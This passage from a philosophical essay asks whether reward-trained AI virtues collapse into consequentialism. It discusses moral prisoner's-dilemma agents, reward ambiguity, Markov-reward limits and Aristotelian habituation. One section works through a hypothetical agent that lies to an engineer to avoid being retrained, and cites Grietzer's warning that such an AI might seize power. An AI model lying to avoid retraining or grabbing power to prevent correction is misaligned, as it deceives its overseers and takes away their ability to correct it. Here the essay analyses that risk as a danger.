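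Agents trained on the hybrid goal have the lowest death rate, but death rate is a utilitarian measure, and Stenseke lists equality, freedom, respect and justice among the values it could miss. A population that kept deaths low by treating a few agents as expendable would score very well. So the designer also makes an ethical choice when deciding how to compare the finished agents, and that choice could be consequentialist even if the choice of reward wasn't.

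### Moral theories as reward functions

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) wrote several moral theories as reward functions and had agents with these rewards play games against each other. The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In their version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. A player always gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

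A selfish agent's reward is its own points. The utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both players' points, and the equality agent's reward is

$$
1-\frac{|R_M-R_O|}{R_M+R_O}
$$

where *R*ₘ is the learner's points and *R*ₒ the opponent's. This is 1 when the two get the same and falls as the gap widens. The kindness agent earns 5 whenever it cooperates and nothing when it defects. The deontological agent, which stands for an ethics of duty, loses 5 if it defects against someone who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets nothing.

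Suppose the opponent cooperated last time. The learner's reward for the next round is then as follows.

| Learner's reward function | Both cooperate | Only the learner defects | Only the opponent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

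If the opponent cooperates again, every reward except the selfish one favours cooperating. If the opponent defects, the equality agent does better by defecting too, because both players then get 2 points. The designer's ethics is easy to find in these agents because it is written in the formulas. The formulas also depend on a judgement that cooperating is kind. In the story that gives the game its name, two suspects cooperate by keeping quiet to the police, which isn't obviously kind to anyone but the other suspect.

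The agents learned by Q-learning. Each agent kept a table estimating the long-run reward for cooperating and for defecting in four situations, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. It started by playing at random, then chose the action with the higher estimate more and more often, and by the end of 10,000 rounds it always did. Tennant and colleagues repeated every pairing 100 times.

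The Q-learning design comes closer than BridgeWorld to turning a virtuous motive into a consequentialist one. A Q-learning agent picks a move because its estimated reward is higher, while a BridgeWorld agent does not use reward estimates. Still, a table of eight numbers is weak evidence that the Q-learning agent has any motive.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everybody. The utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents learned to cooperate with everybody, so they did well together, but the selfish agent exploited them every time. The equality agent defected against the selfish agent, ended in mutual defection with another equality agent in half the runs, and exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs.

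Tennant and colleagues also tried two games with different payoffs. In the volunteer's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, and two selfish agents cooperated with each other in 21% of runs. In the stag hunt, cooperating gives the highest payoff if the other player also cooperates, and the selfish agent cooperated with most of the moral agents in over 55% of runs. The selfish agent's reward function had the same form in every game, so how selfishly an agent behaves depends on the game as well as on the rule for rewarding it.

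### Same conduct, different rewards

Three different theories thus produced the same conduct in the prisoner's dilemma, so someone watching the trained agents play one another couldn't have told the utilitarian from the deontologist. But in the appendix to *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas*, the agents also learned against a fixed player that always defected. The utilitarian and kindness agents kept cooperating with it, while the deontological agent defected in half the runs, because its duty applies only to opponents who have cooperated.

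The same reward function could also produce different conduct. The equality agent's occasional exploitation reflected unfinished learning. When Tennant and colleagues extended training to 50,000 rounds, the agent settled on cooperation in every run. The amount of random play mattered even more. When they trained some agents against their own kind with only 5% random moves from the start, the selfish agents ended up in mutual defection, as exploiters, or as victims, each about a third of the time. The utilitarian agents divided about evenly among four strategies. Early luck had fixed the agents' estimates before they had tried the alternatives properly.

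The critics' claim that a different reward function would have produced different dispositions is therefore only roughly true of these agents. Some very different rewards produced the same disposition, and agents trained on the same reward sometimes developed different ones. The kindness and deontological agents cooperated with their own kind no matter how much they explored, so some rewards determine the disposition more strongly than others.

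### Whether the kindness reward is a rule

Tennant and colleagues call kindness an internal norm and the deontological agent's duty an external one. They say a virtuous agent acts in line with its own values, while a dutiful agent follows society's. But neither reward formula includes the norm's source. The learner receives 5 for cooperating whether the designer had kindness or a regulation in mind.

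The kindness reward looks even more like a rule if the designer subtracts 5 from every reward. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Tennant and colleagues used, this lowers every policy's total by 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 over an endless game, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The kindness agent now gets nothing for cooperating and loses 5 for defecting, which is a penalty for breaking the rule "never defect". The agent labelled virtuous therefore has a stricter and less discerning rule than the deontological agent, whose rule is "never defect against someone who has just cooperated".

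A kind person also cares about the effects of her kindness. The kindness agent receives its 5 points even when a selfish opponent repeatedly takes 4 points from the game and leaves it 1, so its average reward is the same whether or not anyone exploits it. Someone with practical wisdom would eventually wonder whether she was helping a swindler. Ines might reply that she would choose this reward because cooperating is kind. That reason does distinguish her from a rule-maker, but it doesn't change what the agent learns.

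*Bounded Morality* (July 2026), a formal model of moral decision-making, suggests another possible difference by representing virtue as a learned policy with no look-ahead. The agent does its computing during learning, then responds to a situation without working out what will happen next. This captures a real feature of habit and explains why a virtuous response can be quick. But the trained utilitarian and selfish agents also look up their moves in a table, so both have the form of virtue under this definition. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish good dispositions from bad ones.

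Tennant and colleagues classify the equality reward as consequentialist because it depends on how the points turn out. They accept that a virtue can rest on consequences or on norms, and they say that their agents implement very simplified ethical systems. The other of their two basic virtues is hard to distinguish from a rule.

A mixed agent combined the two virtues, on the grounds that real people have more than one. Its reward was β times the equality reward plus 1 − β times a kindness reward scaled down to a maximum of 1. With β at 0.5, it behaved just like the kindness agent and was exploited as often. It began to protect itself only when β rose above 0.8, and then it behaved like a pure equality agent. Considering only the reward for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a defector should earn more than cooperating once β passes 0.625, so slow learning may have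 delayed the change. Adding the two rewards didn't produce an agent that was generous to cooperators and firm with defectors from the start, which is roughly how one would hope a kind and fair person would behave.

### The same rewards in language models

More recent researchers have applied this approach to large language models, which can give reasons for their choices as well as make them. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about dilemmas according to a chosen moral theory. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the model trained to be utilitarian rose from 0.207 to 0.964 on a score for agreement with utilitarianism, and the deontological version rose from 0.207 to 0.657 on its own measure. Virtue ethics proved harder, and *MoralReason* leaves it for further work. This may be because a grader can recognise a comparison of outcomes or an appeal to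 duty more easily than good judgement about a particular case.

Language models seem to share a weakness with the simpler agents. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged models to cooperate but could also make them easier for selfish opponents to exploit. A designer who rewards cooperation as such should expect this weakness in both a language model and an agent that is only a table of eight numbers.

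A designer can also use a moral theory without giving the model any reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) started with two utility functions, one for a purely self-interested player and one for a morally motivated one. It calculated the best moves for each in a prisoner's dilemma where the players take turns, then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate those moves. This is supervised learning, in which a model learns from correct answers rather than from scores on its own attempts. Since there is no reward function, the designer's ethical choice lies in the examples and in the utility function used to pick each move.

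### A template to imitate

Affinity-based learning combines imitation with reward by penalising a program for straying from a template of good behaviour. Maree and Omlin used it to train artificial financial advisers that all aimed to make a profit but had different templates to suit different personalities. The adviser for highly conscientious customers preferred property, and the one for extraverts preferred shares. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* later adopted the method for ethics because models that learn only from reward might look consequentialist, and argued that something besides the reward function should motivate virtuous behaviour.

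Nobody should be equally bold in all circumstances, so a single template for every situation would be a poor model of virtue. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* therefore proposed templates that vary with the situation. In its immigration-officer game, the template might call for bravery half the time when a relative is sick and more often when a relative is dying. Judging how much bravery a situation calls for is part of practical wisdom, but here the designer makes that judgment and the program learns to match the figure she chose.

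The 2022 proposal included no experiments. Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, have since tested templates that vary with the situation, using an adaptation of a board game about a couple. Each player has private targets for some of six traits, including gentleness, discipline and sincerity. In each of 100 scenes, both players choose among three options, which raise or lower their traits. Players gain reward for moving towards their targets and lose it for moving away. Choosing the same option usually raises their satisfaction with the relationship, which must be 30 for each player by the end.

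A typical template gives a 60% probability to the option that serves a favoured trait and 20% to each other option. When each player had one favoured trait, agents with templates met their target for that trait 98–99% of the time, while agents without templates did so just over half the time. The agents with templates also met more of their targets overall, with success rates of 58–63% compared with 39%, and earned slightly more reward.

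Vishwanath and Omlin also tried a template that gave all three options the same probability, so it favoured no trait. It raised the overall success rate to 57%, almost as much as the other templates did. Much of the gain probably came from making the agents vary their choices, which often helps learning. The near-perfect results on the favoured traits are better evidence than the overall improvement that a template can instil a particular tendency.

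The template and reward conflicted most clearly when the template favoured the relationship. Agents reached the satisfaction target 95% of the time, compared with 8% without a template, but their average reward fell from 29.69 to −8.02. They did about as well as before on their private traits. To get this result, Vishwanath and Omlin had to set λ, the weight on the template, to 1,000 instead of the 5 they used for private traits. At that weight, the penalty influences what the agents learn far more than the reward does.

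Vishwanath and Omlin describe basic reinforcement learning as "purely utilitarian" because it relies entirely on its reward function. This confuses how an agent learns with what it learns to value. Tennant's selfish agent also relied entirely on its reward function, but no utilitarian would endorse that reward because it ignored everyone else's points.

In their game, what a template trains depends on the player's target. Targets can be negative, so one player might need a sincerity of +5 and another a sincerity of −4. A template for "sincerity" favours whichever option moves the player towards its target, so it trains the second player to be insincere. Vishwanath and Omlin defend calling these traits virtues by appealing to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues belong to social practices, as strategic imagination belongs to chess. That may make a sincerity of −4 useful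 for winning this game, but it doesn't make insincerity a virtue in a partner.

### Several scores instead of one

The mixed agent's trouble with kindness and equality illustrates why Ghasemi and Crowley want a separate score for each virtue. Adding the scores also makes the result depend on how each one is scaled. Tennant's team shrank the kindness reward from 5 to 1 before adding it to equality. If they had left it at 5, kindness would have counted five times as heavily for no moral reason.

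Suppose the designer scores honesty and kindness separately, each out of ten, and training can produce four versions of the car dealer's program. A blunt version scores 9 for honesty and 2 for kindness, a balanced one 6 and 6, a clumsy one 5 and 5, and a flattering one 2 and 9. The designer can discard the clumsy version, because the balanced one beats it on both scores. None of the remaining three beats another on both. Economists call these three the Pareto set, meaning that switching from any of them to another version can raise one score only by lowering the other.

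The customer, however, will use only one program. If the designer weights the two virtues equally, the balanced version scores highest, with 6 points to 5.5 for each of the others. If honesty gets 60% of the weight, the blunt version scores highest, with 6.2, and if kindness gets 60%, the flattering one does. She could instead require at least 5 points for each virtue, which also selects the balanced version. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that the Pareto set doesn't determine which policy to use. The designer therefore makes an ethical judgment when she lists the virtues and another when she chooses the policy.

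Ghasemi and Crowley also want agents to learn from one another, starting with imperfect exemplars, such as human demonstrations or simple artificial teachers, that offer at least some moral guidance. BridgeWorld gives a reason for caution, since its selfish agents had exemplars too. Someone has to judge which exemplars offer moral guidance, and a high score on the agent's existing goal isn't enough to show that they do.

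Their most useful suggestion is to test the finished agent by changing its partners or reversing its incentives and measuring whether the disposition lasts. BridgeWorld's agents would struggle with such a test if they kept learning. If praise had raised an agent's courage to 0.45 and it were then given the selfish goal, just three rescues would lower its courage to 0.15. It would then ignore a call for help at a stream level of 0.2, which is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's demand for a firm and unchangeable character.

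## What a reward function can show about an agent's ethics

Maximising a reward doesn't necessarily make an agent a consequentialist, though critics of trained virtue tend to assume it does. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023) come close to stating this assumption in *From computational ethics to morality*. They model human moral choice as reinforcement learning and say that an objectively defined reward function gives a framework consistent with consequentialism. They call the result utilitarianism if the reward takes all of humanity into account, and ethical egoism, the view that people should act in their own interest, if it covers only the individual. Neither label fits the kindness agent of Tennant and colleagues, whose reward depended on its own move and not on how anybody fared.

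We learn almost nothing about an agent's ethics from the fact that it maximises some reward, because nearly any behaviour maximises some reward. The assumption implies that we would learn something, so it is wrong.

### A reward for any policy

For any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, we can write a reward function that gives 1 when the agent does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most any step allows, and an agent that departs from it at step *t* loses γᵗ. The policy is therefore optimal for this reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove the same result with rewards of 0 and −1, which rank policies in the same order.

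A reward function can be written for an agent that never lies, whatever the consequences. One can also be written for an agent that saves as many lives as possible, or for one that lies only on Tuesdays, provided it can tell what day it is. All three agents maximise a reward, so maximising a reward can't be what makes one of them a consequentialist.

Policies that choose at random are a partial exception. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A reward can make this mixture optimal only if it makes all three moves equally good, and then always playing rock is optimal too. The exception disappears in a common variant of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to construct a reward that fits any given policy in that setting,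 and concludes that merely finding one is "not particularly meaningful".

A critic may object that a reward for following a policy only restates the policy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar worry that defining goals by behaviour leaves an intelligent agent with little to work out. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't support the assumption that any agent trained by reward is a consequentialist, because a critic who says that some rewards aren't real goals must first check what the agent is rewarded for.

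### Turning other theories into consequentialism

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument since the 1990s, under the name *consequentializing*. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, takes whatever a non-consequentialist theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treats it as relevant to how good the outcome is. If a theory forbids lying, for example, every outcome in which the agent lies is ranked below every outcome in which she doesn't. Telling her to bring about the best available outcome then gives her the same instructions as telling her not to lie. Dreier, in *In Defense of Consequentializing*, holds that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. The ranking of outcomes plays the same role as the reward of 1 for following a policy.

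The recipe only works if different people can rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose a saleswoman can stop five colleagues from lying by telling one lie herself. If all lies are equally bad, one lie is better than five, and she should tell it. To reproduce a strict rule against lying, her ranking has to count her own lie as worse than her colleagues' five, and each colleague's ranking has to give the same extra weight to his own lie. If she could prevent five of her own future lies by lying today, her ranking would also have to count today's lie as worse than the later five. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, therefore describes the project as making value relative to agents and times.

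A reward function can easily give special weight to the agent's own acts, because a designer can reward a program for its own honesty and ignore other agents' honesty. It is less suited to giving special weight to the present act, because the standard formula adds up rewards over time and only the discount factor favours the present.

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown objects that if every theory could be made consequentialist, consequentialism would have no content. He therefore defines it by conditions that some theories fail. One is that all agents share the same ranking of outcomes, which excludes a ranking on which the saleswoman's own lie matters more to her than five others. Another is that there are no moral dilemmas, situations in which every option is wrong. A rule of bringing about the best outcome can't reproduce a theory that allows such dilemmas, because some option is always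 best or tied for best. Portmore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentializing also discusses the complaint that the converted theories are gimmicky.

Schroeder thinks it matters more whether we *should* convert a non-consequentialist theory into consequentialist form than whether we can. Someone who forbids lying thinks that an outcome containing her lie is bad because the lie is wrong. In the converted theory, the lie is wrong because the outcome is bad. The same acts are right and wrong in both theories, but for different reasons, just as Ines and Tom agree about honesty for different reasons. Schroeder argues that economists and decision theorists should worry about this when they convert theories, and the same warning applies to anyone who writes a moral theory as a reward.

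Virtue ethics loses more than a rule against lying does when it is converted into consequentialism. Portmore's version of the equivalence claim, which *Going Algorithmic* sets beside Dreier's, covers only verdicts about acts. A pickpocket who returns a wallet because a policeman is watching performs the same act as an honest person who returns one they found. A ranking that matched every correct verdict about acts would count both as right, but it would leave out everything Aristotle adds about knowledge, choice and character.

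In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore objects to the textbook practice of treating consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics as mutually exclusive. If he is right, critics would need to show both that a trained virtue has a consequentialist form and that this form excludes whatever makes it a virtue.

### A listener who does the opposite

An example shows what the content of a reward does and doesn't affect. Suppose a program knows which of two doors leads to a kitchen, and a hungry visitor asks it for directions. He eats with probability 0.9 if the program tells the truth and 0.1 if it lies. One designer uses reward A, which is 1 if the visitor eats. Another uses reward B, which is 0.8 if the answer is true, whatever happens afterwards.

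Later, the visitor stops trusting the program and takes whichever door it *doesn't* recommend. This swaps the probabilities that he eats. The average rewards are as follows.

| Program's answer | A, visitor follows it | B, visitor follows it | A, visitor does the opposite | B, visitor does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lie | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

While the visitor follows directions, both rewards train the program to tell the truth. If the program tells the truth with probability *q*, it earns 0.1 + 0.8*q* on average under A and 0.8*q* under B. The difference is always 0.1, so A and B rank all policies in the same order and by the same margins. Nobody could tell from the trained program's answers which reward the designer had used.

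Once the visitor starts doing the opposite, a truthful program sends him away hungry nine times out of ten. If both designers have stopped training, both programs keep telling the truth, because nothing inside them has changed. If training continues, the average reward under A becomes 0.9 − 0.8*q*, so lying now earns the most and the program learns to lie. It must occasionally try lying first, because a program that never lies can't learn that lying now gets the visitor fed. Under B the average is still 0.8*q*, so training keeps the program truthful.

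The two trained programs therefore behave alike now, and the difference between their rewards would show only if they were retrained. The critics' advice to read the scoring rule and ignore the talk of honesty helps predict what more training would do, but it is much less useful for predicting what a finished program will do. The example also shows a weakness in Ghasemi and Crowley's proposed test, in which a designer changes the agent's partners and checks whether its disposition lasts. Both frozen programs would pass, including the one whose designer cared only about whether the visitor ate.

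Like the kindness reward, B gives the program no incentive to track what happens to the other party. An honest person who kept seeing the visitor leave hungry would ask him what was wrong or walk him to the kitchen.

A more sophisticated program might change its answer without any retraining if it understood that the visitor was now doing the opposite. Psychologists use a similar test to tell goals from habits in animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a version in which researchers move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, the researchers take this as evidence that it was trying to reach water. If it keeps going there, it may be acting from habit. A researcher could likewise tell the program about the visitor's new behaviour without retraining it. If the program started to lie, it had probably been choosing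 its answers to get him fed.

That would be evidence about the program's motive. We couldn't predict the result from the designer's choice between A and B, because telling the truth and feeding the visitor went together throughout training. A program trained on either one might have come to aim at telling the truth or at feeding people.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

The trouble with A and B is an example of a general problem. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a researcher tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, since every policy then gets the same reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that the ambiguity remains even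 when the policy is fully known, and that the reward functions that fit it can favour different policies in a new environment.

Someone who has to act anyway could pick any reward that fits, prepare for the worst one, or average them. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over a carefully chosen set of rewards. Averaging only A and B with equal weight wouldn't help with the visitor. Once he does the opposite, telling the truth earns (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45 and lying earns (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45. The program's past honesty, however well documented, gives no reason to choose one over the other.

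Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7, for example, has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function expresses. Two functions with different numbers can express the same preferences, as A and B do for as long as the visitor follows directions. So the question of what ethics a reward function contains may have no definite answer unless we say what world the agent is in.

### Standards that no reward expresses

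Some standards have the opposite problem, because no reward of the usual kind fits them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step. It gives the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. If always going left and always going up are both best policies, then a robot that goes left from some squares and up from others does equally well, because the reward at each square doesn't depend on the robot's earlier moves.

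Fairness can run into the same difficulty. Suppose the car dealer wants a program to treat two customers alike, by being blunt with both or gentle with both. Let *b*₁ and *g*₁ be the rewards for being blunt or gentle with the first customer, and *b*₂ and *g*₂ the rewards for the second. The two fair policies earn *b*₁ + *b*₂ and *g*₁ + *g*₂. The two unfair ones earn *b*₁ + *g*₂ and *g*₁ + *b*₂. But

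$$
(b_1+b_2)+(g_1+g_2)=(b_1+g_2)+(g_1+b_2)
$$

so the fair policies can't both earn more than both of the unfair ones, whatever numbers the dealer picks.

The dealer could still get a fair program by rewarding gentleness with both customers, since any single fixed policy is optimal for some reward. But anyone who read that reward function would conclude that he valued gentleness. His actual standard was equal treatment, which the reward function leaves out, and being gentle with both customers is only one way to meet it.

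More memory solves this particular problem. If the program's state includes how it treated the first customer, the dealer can reward it for treating the second the same way. Researchers have developed *reward machines* for such cases, which track relevant past events while the agent acts. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends them to tasks that involve counting, and *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) makes them easier to use by removing the need for special labels in the environment. So a critic can fairly reply that a reward function can capture fairness if it takes account of the past.

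Even with memory, a Markov reward can't express every set of preferences. Bowling and colleagues prove that a set of preferences fits such a reward exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. Under the fifth, adding the same first step before two possible futures can weaken a preference between them, by a factor that depends on the step, but can't reverse it. The dealer's standard of fairness breaks this axiom, because whether it's better to be blunt with the second customer depends on how the program treated the first.

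One of the other four axioms, completeness, is harder for some virtue ethicists to accept. It requires that, for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy as virtues that may not be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that treating every goal as reward excludes values that are incomparable or have no common measure. A designer who believes that justice and mercy are incomparable can still train a program to balance them, but the reward function will trade one off against the other at a rate she doesn't believe exists.

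A similar limit applies to a designer who scores each virtue separately. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce her ranking of all policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the scores. If she puts honesty first and uses kindness only to break ties, then apart from trivial cases, no single Markov reward ranks every policy as she does. The same is generally true if she requires a minimum score for each virtue. She could still choose a reward that ranks her favorite policy first, but training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated setting, so the reward's ranking of the other policies matters too.

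Reward also can't distinguish between agents that differ only in a disposition that never comes into play. Suppose two programs are equally truthful with every customer they meet, but one would lie to a customer who couldn't read the service record. If no such customer ever arrives, the two programs earn the same reward. Abel and colleagues include a case with this structure among their counterexamples. Bowling and colleagues don't regard it as a real failure of reward, because they assume that a preference between policies must rest on a difference in what happens.

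A virtue ethicist should reject that assumption, because a man who would betray his friends under pressure isn't loyal, even if nobody has ever pressured him. The critics are right to see a problem here, because in the standard mathematics of reward, an agent's score depends on what it does and what happens as a result, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. A designer can partly make up for this by training the program on difficult cases, but she can only test the ones she thinks of.

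### Whether the act itself matters

If any behaviour can maximise some reward, the critics need a narrower definition of consequentialism. Peli Grietzer offers one in *After Orthogonality*, an essay on virtue and AI in The Gradient. Grietzer accepts that anyone can rewrite any policy as a utility function, and looks instead at how an agent values whole courses of events. In Grietzer's definition, a consequentialist agent ideally evaluates an act by calculating expected utility. The utility it assigns to a whole course of events must also hardly depend on whether it performs that act, if everything else stays the same.

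For the program at the kitchen doors, this test compares two courses of events that differ only in the program's answer. If the visitor eats in both, reward A gives 1 whether the program tells the truth or lies, while reward B gives 0.8 for the truth and 0 for the lie. If the visitor goes hungry in both, A gives 0 either way, and B's rewards again differ by 0.8. An agent that reasoned with A as its utility function would therefore be a consequentialist, and one that reasoned with B would not. By the same test, the kindness agent's reward for a single round isn't consequentialist either.

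The answer for B is less clear when the program expects many visitors. If they keep coming indefinitely, a program that always tells the truth earns 0.8/(1 − γ) in total. Its present answer contributes 0.8, which is a share of 1 − γ. That share is 70% when γ is 0.3, 10% when γ is 0.9, and 1% when γ is 0.99. Grietzer doesn't say how small the present act's share must be for an agent to count as a consequentialist, but an agent that adds up its own honesty over a long future comes close to being a consequentialist about honesty.

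Such an agent might lie now so that it can stay honest later. Suppose an engineer asks it a question. If it answers truthfully, she will retrain it to lie to everyone from then on. If it lies, she will leave it alone. Under B, the truthful answer earns 0.8 now and nothing later. The lie earns nothing now but 0.8 at every later step, which is worth 0.8γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 7.2, so the agent does much better by lying. At γ = 0.3 it is only about 0.34, so the agent does better by telling the truth.

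Grietzer considers this a serious danger. An AI that wanted to maximise its lifetime transparency might seize power to stop people from making it less transparent. Grietzer's account of virtue avoids this by giving the agent's present conduct priority over its future conduct. A designer who simply rewards each honest act, as Ines does, hasn't made the program put its present conduct first, whatever her reason for valuing honesty.

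Grietzer's earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, describes consequentialism more broadly, as roughly adding up separate instances of value. By that standard, the total reward in reinforcement learning always has a consequentialist form, whatever is rewarded and whatever the discount factor. A version of the critics' assumption is therefore defensible, but only for an agent that has taken the total as its own goal. A program that has only learned to name the right door when asked calculates no utilities, so it isn't a consequentialist by Grietzer's narrower definition, even if its designer trained it on reward A.

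## How repeated behaviour becomes character

A girl of four shares her crayons because her father is cross when she doesn't. At fourteen she gives half her lunch to a friend who forgot his, without thinking about whether anyone would be cross if she didn't. Most people's good habits develop this way, and defenders of trained virtue use this to answer the critics. They argue that if generosity can begin as a way of keeping a parent happy and still become genuine, a program's honesty isn't fake merely because it began with rewards.

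This reply is about the collapse of motive, the claim that an agent acts well only to get the reward. It needs an account of how someone who starts by acting for a reward comes to act for another reason, and of whether anything similar can happen in a machine.

### Steering by pleasure and pain

Aristotle thinks that nobody is born with virtues of character. A stone falls by nature, and throwing it into the air ten thousand times won't change that. People do change with practice, for better or worse. Bad lyre-players became bad by playing the lyre, and facing danger turns some people into cowards. This is why Aristotle says the habits we form when young make "all the difference".

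Pleasure and pain matter to this training because people usually do wrong for pleasure and avoid fine acts because they hurt. A good upbringing therefore has to change what a child enjoys and dislikes. Aristotle calls punishment a kind of cure.

In the last chapter of the *Ethics*, Aristotle explains why educators can't make most people virtuous by argument alone. He says most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment, and have no idea of what is noble because they have never experienced it. Someone who lives by his passions won't listen to arguments against them, so habit has to prepare the student first, as a farmer prepares earth for seed. Aristotle wants laws to govern upbringing because young people rarely find a temperate and hardy life pleasant, though it stops being painful once they are used to it.

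A critic who objects to any moral education that begins with rewards would have to object to how nearly everyone is raised. But she can fairly object to an education that goes no further and leaves people behaving well only because they fear a fine.

### Enjoying an act for what it is

In *Aristotle on learning to be good*, Burnyeat (1980) tries to explain what happens between the fear of punishment and virtue. He uses Aristotle's distinction between "the that", which is knowing that an act is noble or just, and "the because", which is understanding why. The girl's father tells her that sharing is fair, and at first she takes his word for it. By sharing, and coming to enjoy it, she finds out for herself that he was right. She can then say "I have learned that it's fair to share" and mean more than that she was told so. She doesn't have the virtue yet, because that takes practical wisdom.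 She can't explain what makes sharing fair, and she may misjudge the cases where it isn't.

If her father gives her a sticker each time she shares, she may share gladly, but only because she likes getting the sticker. On Burnyeat's reading, she has to enjoy sharing because it is fair, and learning to enjoy it this way is how she comes to value it for itself. Burnyeat describes a fully virtuous person as someone who finds nothing as tempting as the temperate or brave act itself. He adds that it is harder to explain how anyone learns to resist temptation than why some people give in, since appetite explains giving in well enough.

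One difficulty for his account is that learners often don't enjoy the right acts. A frightened recruit doesn't enjoy standing firm, and a greedy child doesn't enjoy giving away crayons. Aristotle remarks that a hard life stops being painful once people are used to it, but that doesn't mean it becomes pleasant. The account may also be circular. If the girl can enjoy sharing as fair only once she cares about fairness, her enjoyment can't be what makes her care.

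Some readers of Aristotle think that pain plays a larger part. On their account, a child first fears punishment, then feels ashamed when others see what she has done, and eventually regrets it even if nobody finds out. This fits what Aristotle says about punishment. It is also compatible with much of Burnyeat's account, since a child who no longer minds losing a crayon can more easily notice her brother's delight.

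Neither account gives much detail on how the sticker stops being the motive. John Stuart Mill proposed a mechanism in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He says money is originally worth only what it will buy, but people associate it so closely with the things it buys that many come to want it for itself, and some would rather keep it than spend it. Mill thought people can come to love virtue in the same way. At first they want it only because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain. The association then makes them want it for its own sake, as part of their happiness. He added that someone who is firmly virtuous can act from habit, without thinking of the pleasure they will get.

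Mill's account explains how people can come to value for its own sake something they first wanted as a means, but it doesn't stop the justification for virtue from collapsing into consequentialism. Mill was a utilitarian, and he wanted people to love virtue for itself because he thought this makes people in general happier. His example of money also shows that the same process produces misers as readily as honest people.

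### What one reward changes

The sticker works on the girl because she wants stickers. Reward can change a program that doesn't want anything, and the arithmetic of a common family of training methods, called *policy-gradient* methods, shows how. Let θ (theta) stand for the adjustable numbers inside the program. After the program gives an answer *a* in a situation *s* and earns a reward *R*, the simplest of these methods makes this change:

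$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)
$$

The last factor is the direction of change in θ that would make the answer just given more likely. The designer picks a small step size, α (alpha), which controls how far θ moves each time.

Imagine that the car dealer's program has a single adjustable number and a single decision, whether to tell the truth about a gearbox. It tells the truth with probability

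$$
p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}
$$

For this program, the last factor in the update is 1 − *p* after a true answer and −*p* after a false one. At the start θ is 0, so *p* is 0.5. The program happens to tell the truth and earns 1 point. With a step size of 0.5, θ rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, which raises the probability of telling the truth from 0.5 to about 0.56.

If the program had lied instead and lost a point, the change would have been 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.5), which is also 0.25. Rewarding the truth and penalising the lie therefore have the same effect at this first step, so the scholars' dispute about whether pleasure or pain does more to form character has no counterpart here.

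The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. A reward of 10 with a step size of 0.05 produces the same change as a reward of 1 with a step size of 0.5, and a reward of zero leaves the program unchanged, whatever its answer. The training procedure receives the reward and uses it to adjust θ, although textbooks say that the agent receives it. When the next customer asks about a gearbox, the program's answer depends on θ and a random draw, not on a record of past rewards or a forecast of future ones.

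After about 160 answers, on average, θ reaches 5 and the program tells the truth more than 99% of the time. Another true answer then moves θ by only about 0.003, so the habit has nearly stopped growing. If the developer then switches off training, the program will keep telling the truth at the same rate, even though it can no longer earn points.

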